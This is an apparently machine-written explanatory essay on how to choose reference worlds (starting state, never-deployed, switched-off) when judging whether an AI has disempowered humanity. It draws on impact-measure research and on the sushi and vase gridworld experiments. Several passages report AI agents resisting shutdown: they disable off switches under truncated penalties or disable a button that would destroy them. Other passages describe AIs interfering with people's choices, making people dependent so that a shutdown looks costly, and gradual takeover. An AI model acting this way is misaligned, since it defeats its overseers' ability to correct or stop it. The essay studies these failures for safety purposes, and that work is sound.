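# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether an AI has disempowered humanity

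## Why the judgement needs a reference world

AI disempowers people when it reduces their power, meaning how far they can bring about the outcomes they might choose. The losses that researchers study range from one person having fewer options after a colleague gets an AI assistant to humanity being permanently excluded from decisions about its own future. Judging any of these losses means comparing the power people have with the power they have in another state of affairs, called the reference world or baseline. A reference world can be real, such as the world as it was last year, or counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the AI had acted differently or had not existed. Most of the candidate baselines come from research on impact measures, which are penalties for changing the world more than a task requires.

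In an invented case, a company deploys an AI system that people come to use throughout work and government. An index of human power, running from 0 to 100, is at 80 on the day of deployment and at 55 ten years later. If the company had never deployed this AI but other AI systems had kept developing, the index would now be 60. If nobody had built advanced AI at all, it would be 78. If the operators switched the AI off today, the index would fall to 40, because people depend on it.

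| Reference world | Index there | Index in the actual world | Verdict on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world on the day of deployment (starting-state baseline) | 80 | 55 | loss of 25 |
| This AI never deployed, other AI systems continuing (never-deployed baseline) | 60 | 55 | loss of 5 |
| No advanced AI at all (default trajectory without AI) | 78 | 55 | loss of 23 |
| The AI switched off now | 40 | 55 | gain of 15 |

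Someone who reports a loss of 5 and someone who reports a loss of 25 may agree about everything that happened. Of the 25 points, 2 would have been lost without any advanced AI, other AI systems would have taken a further 18 without this one, and this AI added the last 5. The shares could differ if the systems were removed in another order. The gain of 15 describes what withdrawing the AI would do from here and leaves out how people got here. It could be correct even if the AI caused the helplessness that makes withdrawal harmful. An operator deciding whether to switch the AI off needs to know the withdrawal figure of 40, but that figure would badly mislead a court deciding what the company owes for the past ten years.

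### What people lose

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales 2024) starts from two older notions of power. *Power over* someone is the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. It does not always disempower people. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls power over people *domination* when it is illegitimate. *Power to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales concentrates on those that make up a flourishing life, such as finding food and shelter or forming social ties. Losing that capacity is *incapacitation*. Bales then adds *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses "whatever influence we would otherwise have" over the decisions that shape civilisation.

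The accounts of "power over" and of disenfranchisement both use the word "otherwise", so the concept already involves a counterfactual. But Bales also describes disenfranchisement without one, as the extent to which humans lack influence over civilisation's shape. The two wordings can lead to different judgements in a case Bales discusses, where humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and builds a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and run a galaxy-wide civilisation. People have lost little compared with today, since nobody governs another star system now, but they have lost nearly all of the galaxy compared with a future in which humans would have settled it themselves. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, and ties the answer to whether the outcome is undesirable. Specifying the reference world would settle much of the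 dispute before anyone had to decide how desirable the outcome is.

Humanity can be disempowered without a takeover. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking in each. People lose explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, but they also lose a less obvious form of influence. Societal systems have tended to suit people because they could not run without people's participation, and that pressure weakens as the participation becomes unnecessary. Losses in one domain can cause losses in another, since economic power shapes both culture and politics, and the paper argues that the result could be effectively irreversible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines control at the scale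 of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future it inhabits. On this account, humanity can lose control gradually through many local acts of delegation, often rational ones. Because such a process has no single day on which power changes hands, a simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of decades of other history.

Disempowerment is different from a loss of welfare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as a separate endpoint a world in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. This endpoint requires that people have no realistic way to regain that influence, so more automation alone does not qualify. An index based on incomes or life expectancy could rise throughout such a history.

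User approval is no better a substitute for a reference world. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

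Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment more narrowly than the ten-year index does. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements inauthentic or their actions out of line with their values, all of which are outcomes. A woman who asks an AI to draft her public comment on a forest clearance, and sends one that misstates her view, meets this definition even though she could have written her own. Her case would not change an index of what people are able to do. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat every lost skill as a loss of power. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered.

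### The comparison as a subtraction

All four verdicts in the ten-year example come from one formula:

$$\text{disempowerment} = P(\text{reference world}) - P(\text{actual world})$$

where $P$ is some measure of human power and a positive result is a loss. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give a fully worked instance. They study an AI assistant that helps one person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, shares the same space. (Their everyday case is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms, so that the rest of the team finds it harder to arrange its own work.) In lighter notation than theirs, the definition reads

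$$D = J(\text{reference policy}) - J(\text{actual policy}).$$

Here $D$ is the bystander's disempowerment. A policy is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation, and the reference policy belongs to a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. $J$ is the bystander's empowerment, added up over the episode with later moments counting for less. Empowerment at any moment is the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state in which the world ends up. This is roughly how many bits an observer of the end state learns about what the bystander did. If the assistant has pushed a box into a doorway so that every move leaves the bystander in the same room, empowerment drops towards zero. Only the assistant differs between the two sides of the subtraction; the environment and the two people's rules of behaviour stay the same. In small simulated worlds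 of squares, walls and boxes, Yang and colleagues found that the bystander lost empowerment in between 27% and 96% of layouts, depending on the conditions. Those percentages are relative to their reference assistant, and a different one could change them.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the same subtraction with different terms. The first term is what a person could have attained alone at the outset, before any contact with an AI adviser. The second is what the person can be expected to attain with the adviser, valued by the goals they held at the outset. If the goals were not held fixed, an adviser that talked people into wanting less would look harmless.

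Anyone who uses the formula has to choose a measure of power, a reference world and a rule for counting differences, and changing any one of these choices alone can change the verdict. The measure is the easiest to take for granted. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) take the probability that a person attains each possible goal, discounted for delay, and raise it to an exponent greater than one (they favour squaring). They then add up the results and take the logarithm to base 2. By this measure, someone who can secure any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power.

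Suppose an AI replaces a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of possible results. If we ignore delay and count only these outcomes as goals, the person could at first reach either of two goals with certainty, which gives $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. After the change, they can reach any of four goals with probability one half, which gives $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits. The mutual information between the person's choice and the result stays at 1 bit if they pick evenly between the options, because the result still reveals which option they picked. The first measure therefore shows a total loss and the second shows none, even though both use the same reference world.

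Judging a whole population raises a further difficulty, because the result depends on how individuals' power is combined. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives extra weight to the people with the least power. At one setting of its inequality parameter, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain to three others who started with 1 bit each. Under a plain average, a large enough gain to any one of those three would cancel the loss.

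Earlier research on harm also had to choose a reference world. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They found that this account needs a statement of what would have happened instead. The natural comparison for a medicine is a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it is what standard clinical practice would have produced. Their measure therefore takes a default action as an input. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default value and counts an outcome as harm only if it also falls below that value. With a default value of 50 on the ten-year index, the drop from 60 to 55 would not count. This suits a judge who cares about a minimum that everyone should have, but it lets an AI take a great deal from people who start well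 above that minimum.

The rule for counting differences determines whether gains count. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, name the two common options. A truncated difference, $\max(d, 0)$, counts only losses against the reference world. An absolute difference, $|d|$, counts gains and losses alike. The two agree for the first three rows of the table. In the last row, $d$ is −15, so the truncated difference is 0 and the absolute difference is 15.

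The result also depends on whether we apply the rule to each person or to the total. Suppose Ana and Ben would each be at 40 in the reference world, but in the actual world Ana is at 60 and Ben is at 25. Their total is 85 in the actual world and 80 in the reference world, so the truncated difference between the totals is zero. If we truncate each person's difference before adding, the loss is 15, all of it Ben's. The sum of their absolute differences is 35.

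Richens and colleagues describe a medical case in which the judgement of harm depends on the reference world. Half of all untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, so survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments. The difference appears when we compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment and count only the losses. The first treatment then does no harm, while under the second, one patient in ten dies who would have lived untreated.

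### Judging a history and setting a target

When an auditor applies the subtraction to the past, the AI has already acted, so a badly chosen reference world produces a misleading report but no further damage. If developers put the same subtraction into an AI's objective, however, the reference world also affects what the AI learns to do. In the scheme that Krakovna and colleagues analyse, the agent receives at each step its reward for the task minus a multiple of its deviation from the baseline. Training then favours any behaviour that makes the deviation small, including behaviour that nobody had in mind.

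The baseline's effect depends on the counting rule. Suppose the power that people have in the reference world is a fixed number $c$, and the AI has to minimise $c - P$, where $P$ is the power people actually have. Minimising $c - P$ is the same as maximising $P$, whatever $c$ is. So the baseline has no effect on the AI's conduct, even though it decided the auditor's verdict. Richens and colleagues prove a related result for harm. The expected gain over the default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an agent that maximises this gain will accept any added harm that comes with an equal added benefit. The agent takes special care to avoid harm only if its objective gives harm extra weight.

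Truncation makes the score depend on $c$ again. The AI then has a reason to keep human power from falling below $c$, whoever causes the fall, but no reason to raise it above $c$. With an absolute difference, the score is best when human power is exactly $c$, so the AI also has a reason to undo any gains above $c$. These incentives lead to three kinds of bad conduct.

Interference means preventing changes that people or nature would have brought about, in order to stay close to the reference world. For example, a gardening robot whose penalty grows with every difference from the garden on its first day locks out the tree surgeon the owner has hired. The same could happen in the ten-year example. Suppose the 2 points that people would have lost without any AI came from a referendum in which they handed some local decisions to a regional authority. An AI with a target of 80 would then have a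 reason to obstruct the referendum, whereas an auditor who used 80 as the baseline would only blame the AI for 2 points too many.

Offsetting means undoing one's own effects to return to the reference world, whether or not anyone wanted those effects. For example, a travel assistant asked to find a stranded driver a new route to the airport does so, then cancels her seat on the flight because she would have missed it without the assistant's help.

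Passivity means that an AI does nothing because inaction never counts as a fault. For example, a home monitoring system detects smoke at night and stays silent, and the house burns down. If the reference world is one in which the system does nothing, the house burns down there too, so the system's silence does not count as a fault. Richens and colleagues point to an old ambiguity in Isaac Asimov's fictional law, which forbids a robot to allow humanity, "by inaction", to come to harm. It is unclear whether a robot that stands by causes harm or only fails to give a benefit. An auditor can describe what happened without settling this question, but developers who make inaction the reference world have decided, perhaps without noticing, that inaction only fails to give a benefit.

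Neither counting rule avoids all of these problems. Truncation removes the reason to cancel the driver's seat, since her catching the flight is a gain, but Krakovna and colleagues observed a drawback in a small simulation. Their agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise have stopped it before it reached its goal. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, the agent disabled the switch under the truncated penalties they tested but not under the absolute ones. This is probably because disabling the switch leaves more states within the agent's reach, which truncation counts as a gain and doesn't penalise. The absolute penalties, however, also discourage the agent from making changes people would welcome. All these penalties measured what the agent itself could still reach or achieve. Heitzig and Potham observe that impact measures generally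 take the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability.

So far the AI has been unable to affect $c$. In the last row of the table it can, because the 40 is a result of ten years of the AI's conduct. An AI that must maximise the gain over "switched off now" can raise the 55 or lower the 40. If it made people so reliant on it that a shutdown would leave them at 20, the gain would grow from 15 to 35 without anyone becoming more able to do anything.

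Developers could drop the reference world and have the AI increase human power instead. Heitzig and Potham recommend against fully maximising it, because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which a maximiser could drive to undesirable states. Even a milder version of the agent, which only favours the actions that score best, would in most of the cases they model disable a button that destroys it, because people have more power with its help than without it. They also mention replacing the goal with a constraint that long-term human power must not fall below its starting level. That reintroduces a reference world, and they warn that no available course of action may satisfy the constraint.

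## Comparing with the world on the day of deployment

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was on the day the operators deployed the AI. Its main advantage is that people observed this world, so an auditor can look up how many people voted, ran a business or sat on a jury that year. Every counterfactual baseline requires estimating a history that never happened. In the ten-year example, the 80 is a measurement, while the 60 and the 78 are estimates that the company's lawyers could dispute.

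Records mostly show what people did, though, not what they could have done. In Heitzig and Potham's formulas, even long-term human power on the first day is a forecast, because it adds up people's power at all later moments using a model of how people and the AI will behave. Still, an auditor can ask living people what they are able to do, or watch them try.

The baseline also assumes that the world is already arranged to suit people. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a world that may reflect human preferences. A random change to a tidy office, for example, will probably make it worse. The argument is much weaker for elections and inventions, because people make these changes deliberately, expecting to be better off.

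### Penalties for changing the world

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage. Researchers developed impact measures to address this problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a penalty on large changes as a coarse substitute for a complete list.

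Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The state $s'$ is the baseline, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Under the starting-state baseline, $s'$ is always $s_0$, the state at deployment. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler, but it would prevent a robot from ever making an omelette.

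The deviation measures start from reachability, $R(x; y)$, which measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise it shrinks with each step needed, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The simplest deviation measure, unreachability, is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. It gives the same maximum penalty of 1 for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone.

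Krakovna and colleagues designed *relative reachability* to register the size of the damage:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

For every possible state $s$ of the environment, the formula measures how much harder $s$ has become to reach than it is from the baseline, counting any improvement as zero, and then averages the results. Suppose an environment has 200 states, all reachable at the start, and we ignore discounting. An action that puts 20 of them permanently out of reach scores 0.1, and one that puts 180 out of reach scores 0.9. *Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of reward functions and averages how much the agent's best possible score on each has changed, in either direction.

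Both measures track the agent's own options, so other people's options affect the penalty only where they overlap with the agent's. *Be Considerate* (2021) instead has the agent consider those who will act in the environment after it. The agent doesn't need to know who they are or what they want, because it uses a distribution over possible value functions to represent their welfare and their continued ability to act. But measuring other people's options does not by itself fix a bad baseline.

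### The sushi experiment

Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent penalised for its distance from the initial state would resist every other source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Krakovna and colleagues then built a small test environment in which this could happen.

Their agents used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. The researchers combined three baselines (the starting state, the never-deployed baseline and the step-by-step baseline) with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They also varied the discounting and compared truncated with absolute differences. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept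 the best one. They judged performance by the designer's true wishes, which the agent never saw, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. They averaged the scores over 20 random seeds.

In the sushi environment, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, a task unrelated to the food. It can get there equally fast whether or not it steps into the dish's square. Stepping there takes the dish off the belt, so the person gets nothing to eat.

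An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no incentive to take the dish or leave it, so it presumably took it now and then by chance. When the penalty was relative reachability or attainable utility, measured against the starting state, the agent learned to take the dish away and scored 0. With the other two baselines, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty.

So the agent behaved worse with this safety penalty than with none. A different $\beta$ would probably not have helped, since the researchers had already kept the best of the eight values. The agent loses nothing by taking the dish, so even a very light penalty can determine which of the two routes it takes.

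The formula shows why. At the start, the agent can reach many arrangements of the room that include a dish. Once the person eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach any of them, and each one adds to the sum. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach the arrangements in which the dish is somewhere else in the room. The calculation doesn't depend on who caused a loss. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna gives the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. An agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take the sandwich away, because eating it would remove every option that involves the sandwich.

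Measuring the diner's options instead of the agent's would not reliably help. Once the diner eats her lunch, she can no longer sell it, share it or save it for the evening. Unless the measure counts being fed as a gain in power, an AI that protects her starting options has a reason to delay the meal.

Unreachability did not produce interference, but only because the belt in this gridworld never runs backwards. The starting state includes the dish at its first position, so the agent cannot restore that state after the first move. The penalty then stays at its maximum of 1, and a constant penalty cannot affect the agent's choices. On AXRP, Krakovna calls this an artefact of the gridworld and says that one would expect the measure to cause interference.

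A penalty that required all of society to remain exactly as it was at deployment would behave the same way. It would reach its maximum by the second day and then have no influence. A designer would have to use a graded measure, such as an index of human power, but the graded measures were the ones that led to interference in the sushi test.

Relative reachability and attainable utility did well with the starting-state baseline in the other three environments, which involved a box, a vase and an off switch. The restaurant was the only environment with a person pursuing a goal. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' view that the baseline works well where the agent is the only source of change.

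### Interference without a reference world

Dropping the comparison does not solve the problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same environment. So they give the agent extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state of the environment. This reward does not refer to the starting state, but it still gives the agent a reason to keep food away from people, because nobody can use a dish for a future task once someone has eaten it.

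The paper also gives interference a formal definition. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra one, and let $\pi'$ be a default policy such as doing nothing. There is an incentive to interfere if some other policy $\pi$ does better than the default from the start:

$$W_{\pi}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0),$$

where $W$ is the total extra reward that a policy can expect, with later rewards discounted. An agent with no task should have no reason to do anything except follow the default.

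A world with two states is enough to produce the incentive. Call them "served" and "eaten". By default the first turns into the second, and nothing turns it back, but the agent can hold the world at "served". While it does so, both states remain available as future goals. Once the meal is over, only "eaten" is available. If $F$ is the probability that a future task has a given state as its goal and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, then preventing the meal pays whenever

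$$F(\text{served}) > (1-\gamma)\, F(\text{eaten}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has a reason to let the meal go ahead only if future tasks are more than 100 times as likely to need an eaten dish as an uneaten one.

In this paper's version of the restaurant, the agent must take a longer path to its goal to interfere with the sushi. An agent that computed the exact future-task reward still interfered once per episode, while an agent without that reward never did. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered 0.64 times per episode on average. The researchers then introduced a counterfactual, which the starting-state baseline was meant to avoid. They gave credit for a future task only if a reference agent that had followed the default policy could complete it too. Interference fell to 0 in the exact version and 0.05 in the approximate one.

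An AI that promotes human power can face a milder form of the same conflict. Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys an irreversible order, partly because waiting leaves the decision with the person for longer. In one of their examples, the person errs 10% of the time and discounts the future slowly, and the robot asks once. It eventually obeys, because the person could not attain the goal if their orders were never carried out.

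Alignment researchers also call interference *clinginess*. The term comes up in *worrying about the vase whitelisting*, an online discussion of a proposal to penalise every change that is not on an approved list. One critic argued that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI misbehave, and that this one would, because the AI would try to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. The proposer agreed that clinginess was the main problem, and gave the example of a clingy AI that cures people of cancer and then probably puts them in stasis, because they would otherwise go on to break things.

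### Holding human power at its starting level

Software agents already work in places where they could interfere with others. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents complete harmless tasks by disrupting other useful work on the same computer. In those tests, the motive to disrupt would come from the task itself. A starting-state penalty would add another reason to halt other people's programs, because it penalizes the agent for every change since its launch, including changes those programs make.

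In the ten-year example, an AI that must keep human power at 80 has a reason to obstruct both the referendum and any election whose likely winner has promised to abolish local school boards or other bodies through which people have a say. If the penalty uses an absolute difference, the AI may even oppose giving the vote to sixteen-year-olds.

Inventions cause a similar problem. A cheap translation device lets millions of people work abroad but leaves professional interpreters with fewer options. An AI that counts each person's losses separately and ignores gains has a reason to keep the device off the market. A starting-state baseline protects whoever held power on the day of deployment, however they came to hold it. An AI following the same rule under serfdom would have protected it, because abolition took power from landowners and the serfs' far larger gain would not have counted.

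Interference seems most defensible against other AI systems. In the ten-year example they would take 18 points of human power even without this AI, and many people would welcome protection from that. But an AI that must hold the index at 80 has as much reason to stop a hospital from buying a competitor's scheduling software as to stop a rival system from blackmailing a minister, if each would reduce human power by the same amount. To hold the index there reliably, it would need authority over other developers and their customers. If nobody had legitimately given it that authority, this would be what Bales calls domination.

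Voluntary delegation is the hardest case. Suppose a man hands his finances to his daughter. If he can take them back whenever he likes, a measure based on attainable goals may show no loss of power, and even a gain if she manages them better. If he can't take them back, his power probably falls, and an AI meant to preserve his power has a reason to prevent a choice he made freely. Gradual disempowerment could consist largely of such choices, made by millions of people and institutions. An AI that blocked them all might well prevent it, but would do so by taking away people's freedom to decide who acts for them.

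Moving the reference point forward may not help either. Heitzig and Potham also mention a stricter constraint, that long-term human power must never decrease, which makes every gain a new minimum. If a government gave citizens' assemblies extra powers for a year, the AI could have a reason to stop those powers from lapsing, even though everyone had agreed they were temporary.

A steady index can also hide large changes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, so an agent could swap the sushi for a vase without registering a loss. Similarly, an AI could keep the index at 80 while people lost control over their government and gained a wider choice of consumer goods.

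### When a fixed date is the right yardstick

The starting state can still be a good baseline for a robot that cleans an empty office overnight. Little else changes there before morning, so the office as the robot found it is nearly the same as the office would have been without the robot. The difference between the two grows as time passes and as more people act in the same place, so a ten-year deployment across a whole society is close to the worst case for this baseline.

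A fixed-date baseline is safer in an audit because an audit doesn't steer an AI's behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline that constrains behaviour from a reference value for judging performance. A fixed date works well as a reference value if the question is simply how much has changed.

Researchers have proposed several measures that an auditor could start tracking now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of AI spending that no human supervises, and the proportion of widely consumed content that people create. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many humans remain in "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a decision, because no single change in gradual disempowerment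 looks catastrophic. A comparison with last month could thus miss a decline that a comparison with the first day would show. Someone has to take the first reading on time, because nobody can go back later and test what people could do without AI.

The result of comparing the present with a past date depends on which date is chosen and what is measured. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that democracy for the average global citizen has fallen back to its 1978 level. V-Dem also finds that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015. Both findings can be true because they use different dates, and the first describes the average person while the second counts countries. An auditor of human power who chose the baseline date after seeing the data could make the loss look large or small. Committing in advance to the date of deployment removes that choice.

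Comparing with a fixed date cannot show how much of a change the AI caused. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, a set of measures for tracking AI's effects on society, Jackson warns that AI may change society in ways that are hard to notice and hard to attribute to it. The 25-point fall in the ten-year example is a good reason to investigate, but it does not determine what the company owes. A fixed baseline can also become outdated. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* lists its own fixed baseline as a limitation because unaided skill fades with disuse.

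A developer can also turn an audit into a target without intending to. Suppose a developer tests several versions of an AI and releases the one under which the index stays closest to its level at deployment. The developer may have picked the version that interferes most, even though none of them was trained on the index.

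## Comparing with a world in which the AI was never switched on

The never-deployed baseline compares the present with what it would be if nobody had ever switched the AI on, to separate what the AI did from what would have happened anyway. In the ten-year example, the index would be 60 without the AI instead of 55, so the AI accounts for 5 of the 25 points that people have lost since deployment. But an AI that has to stay close to this reference world has a reason to undo its own work, including work that people wanted.

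### A signal that fails to arrive

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this baseline for very powerful AI systems with simple goals. An AI told to filter spam, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. Their AI maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures how far the world differs from one in which the AI never came on, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that success at the task can never pay for an unlimited impact.

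To give "never came on" a definite meaning, the designers make the AI's start depend on chance. The start signal runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The AI estimates how probable various futures are given $X$ and given $\neg X$, and $R$ grows with the gap between the two estimates. The designers can make a blocked signal as unlikely as they like, because the probability of a future given $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

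A random fault also gives no evidence about the rest of the world, which matters when we judge a real company. Suppose we conditioned on "the company decided not to deploy" instead. Companies may hold back because of a strict new law, which would restrain other AI systems too. The index in such worlds might be 70, making the loss 15 instead of 5. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity and mention that a causal supposition might sometimes be preferable. The causal question seems the right one for deciding what an AI is responsible for, and conditioning on a random fault comes close to answering it.

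Two worlds always differ in the position of their atoms, so $R$ has to pick out differences that matter. One proposal describes each world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of perhaps billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest gap in probability:

$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|.$$

An AI would find it hard to take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities. Another proposal is to check whether knowing $X$ changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set meant to include whatever humans may care about. A third is to measure how much data from the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. The more data the reasoner needs, the lower the impact.

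The version with utility functions is the easiest to adapt to human power, because each function can be replaced with people's ability to attain a particular goal. The version based on detection would work poorly for an auditor, because it gives the AI a reason to leave no evidence.

Comparing probabilities also avoids blaming the AI for chance effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves breakfast to a capricious voter, who then changes the result of a very close election. Nobody could have predicted that change from the breakfast, so each candidate's chances are about the same given $X$ as given $\neg X$. An auditor who compared a single history with the AI to a single history without it would blame the AI for everything the winner did in office. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities for this reason, though in 2021 they knew of no penalty that did so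 in practice.

### Never switched on, or switched on but idle

Later experiments mostly replaced the blocked signal with an agent that takes a "do nothing" action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is a slightly different world, because an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present. For example, a hospital that has installed a diagnostic AI may stop hiring radiologists while the system is still unused, because its managers expect to start it next month.

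If the index in the ten-year example would be 58 with the AI installed but idle, then 2 of the 5 lost points come from its presence and 3 from its conduct. A court judging the company would want to count all 5, since the company chose to deploy the AI. Developers who want to improve the AI's behaviour need to measure the 3 points that come from its conduct. If they train it using the world without it as the baseline, they also give it a reason to cancel the 2-point effect of its presence, perhaps by convincing the hospital's managers that it will never work.

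Armstrong and Levinstein try to remove the effect of the AI's presence by sealing it in a box, so that people cannot see whether it is active and any difference between the worlds comes from its decisions. This might work for a research system that sends out one message, but it cannot work for a product that people use throughout government. They also warn that news of the AI having done anything at all might affect economic policy and the development of AI. In that case no value of $\mu$ may be safe, because the AI can only do nothing or have a large impact.

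Another problem is that if the AI fails to start, its engineers will probably try again. The reference world then contains the same AI, running one day late, and that world's index ends up near 55. The subtraction gives a loss of about zero, however much power the AI took. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the problem in a footnote and suggest that designers could make the AI ignore later attempts to start it. An auditor would similarly have to stipulate that nobody in the reference world switches the AI on later.

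### Why interference mostly disappears

In the sushi restaurant, the diner eats the dish whether or not the agent acts. The options that involve the dish are therefore lost in both worlds, and the agent gains nothing by taking the dish off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues proved a general version of this for their future-task reward, provided that nothing in the environment happens by chance. The agent's credit for each possible future task is then

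$$\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task, $n'$ is the number a reference agent would need after doing nothing so far, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The credit can never exceed the reference agent's own score, $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that does nothing is in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets the full amount. No other policy can do better, and an agent with no task has no reason to interfere.

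This argument fails when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the diner eats the dish with probability one half, independently in each world. If the agent does nothing, the dish survives in both worlds a quarter of the time. If the agent grabs the dish, it always survives in the agent's world, so it survives in both worlds half the time. The agent therefore gets more credit for tasks that need the dish if it grabs it. Designers can avoid this by using the same random draws in both worlds, or by comparing probabilities as Armstrong and Levinstein do.

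In the ten-year example, the referendum costs people 2 points with or without the AI, so the AI has no reason to obstruct it. But other AI systems also take their 18 points in both worlds, so the AI has no reason to oppose them either. Krakovna and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, the baseline describes what happens by default, and the agent does not cause those events, though they may be bad.

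The AI can again have a reason to interfere when people make choices because of it. Suppose a fishing cooperative is so pleased with an AI's forecasts that its members vote to dissolve their own planning committee. They wouldn't have held this vote without the AI, so the lost power counts against the AI, which then has a reason to prevent the vote or make its forecasts worse. This baseline protects only the choices people would have made without the AI, and there may be few of those left after the AI has been widely used for ten years.

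### The vase on the belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor-belt environment to test for offsetting, in which a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour.

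When the researchers penalised differences from a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, most versions of the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back to break. The vase breaks in the reference world because nobody rescues it. The agent gets its reward once but is penalised at every step at which its world still differs from that one, so a penalty far too small to deter the rescue is enough to make the agent reverse it. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per step and 16 steps remain after the rescue. The agent loses 1.6 points if it leaves the vase off the belt, but only about 0.4 if it puts the vase back and the vase breaks within four steps.

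The table shows what each penalty led to under this baseline, both with the vase and in a separate test with an off switch.

| Penalty | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | put back | left alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | kept safe | left alone |
| Relative reachability, discounted, truncated | put back | disabled |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, truncated | kept safe | disabled |
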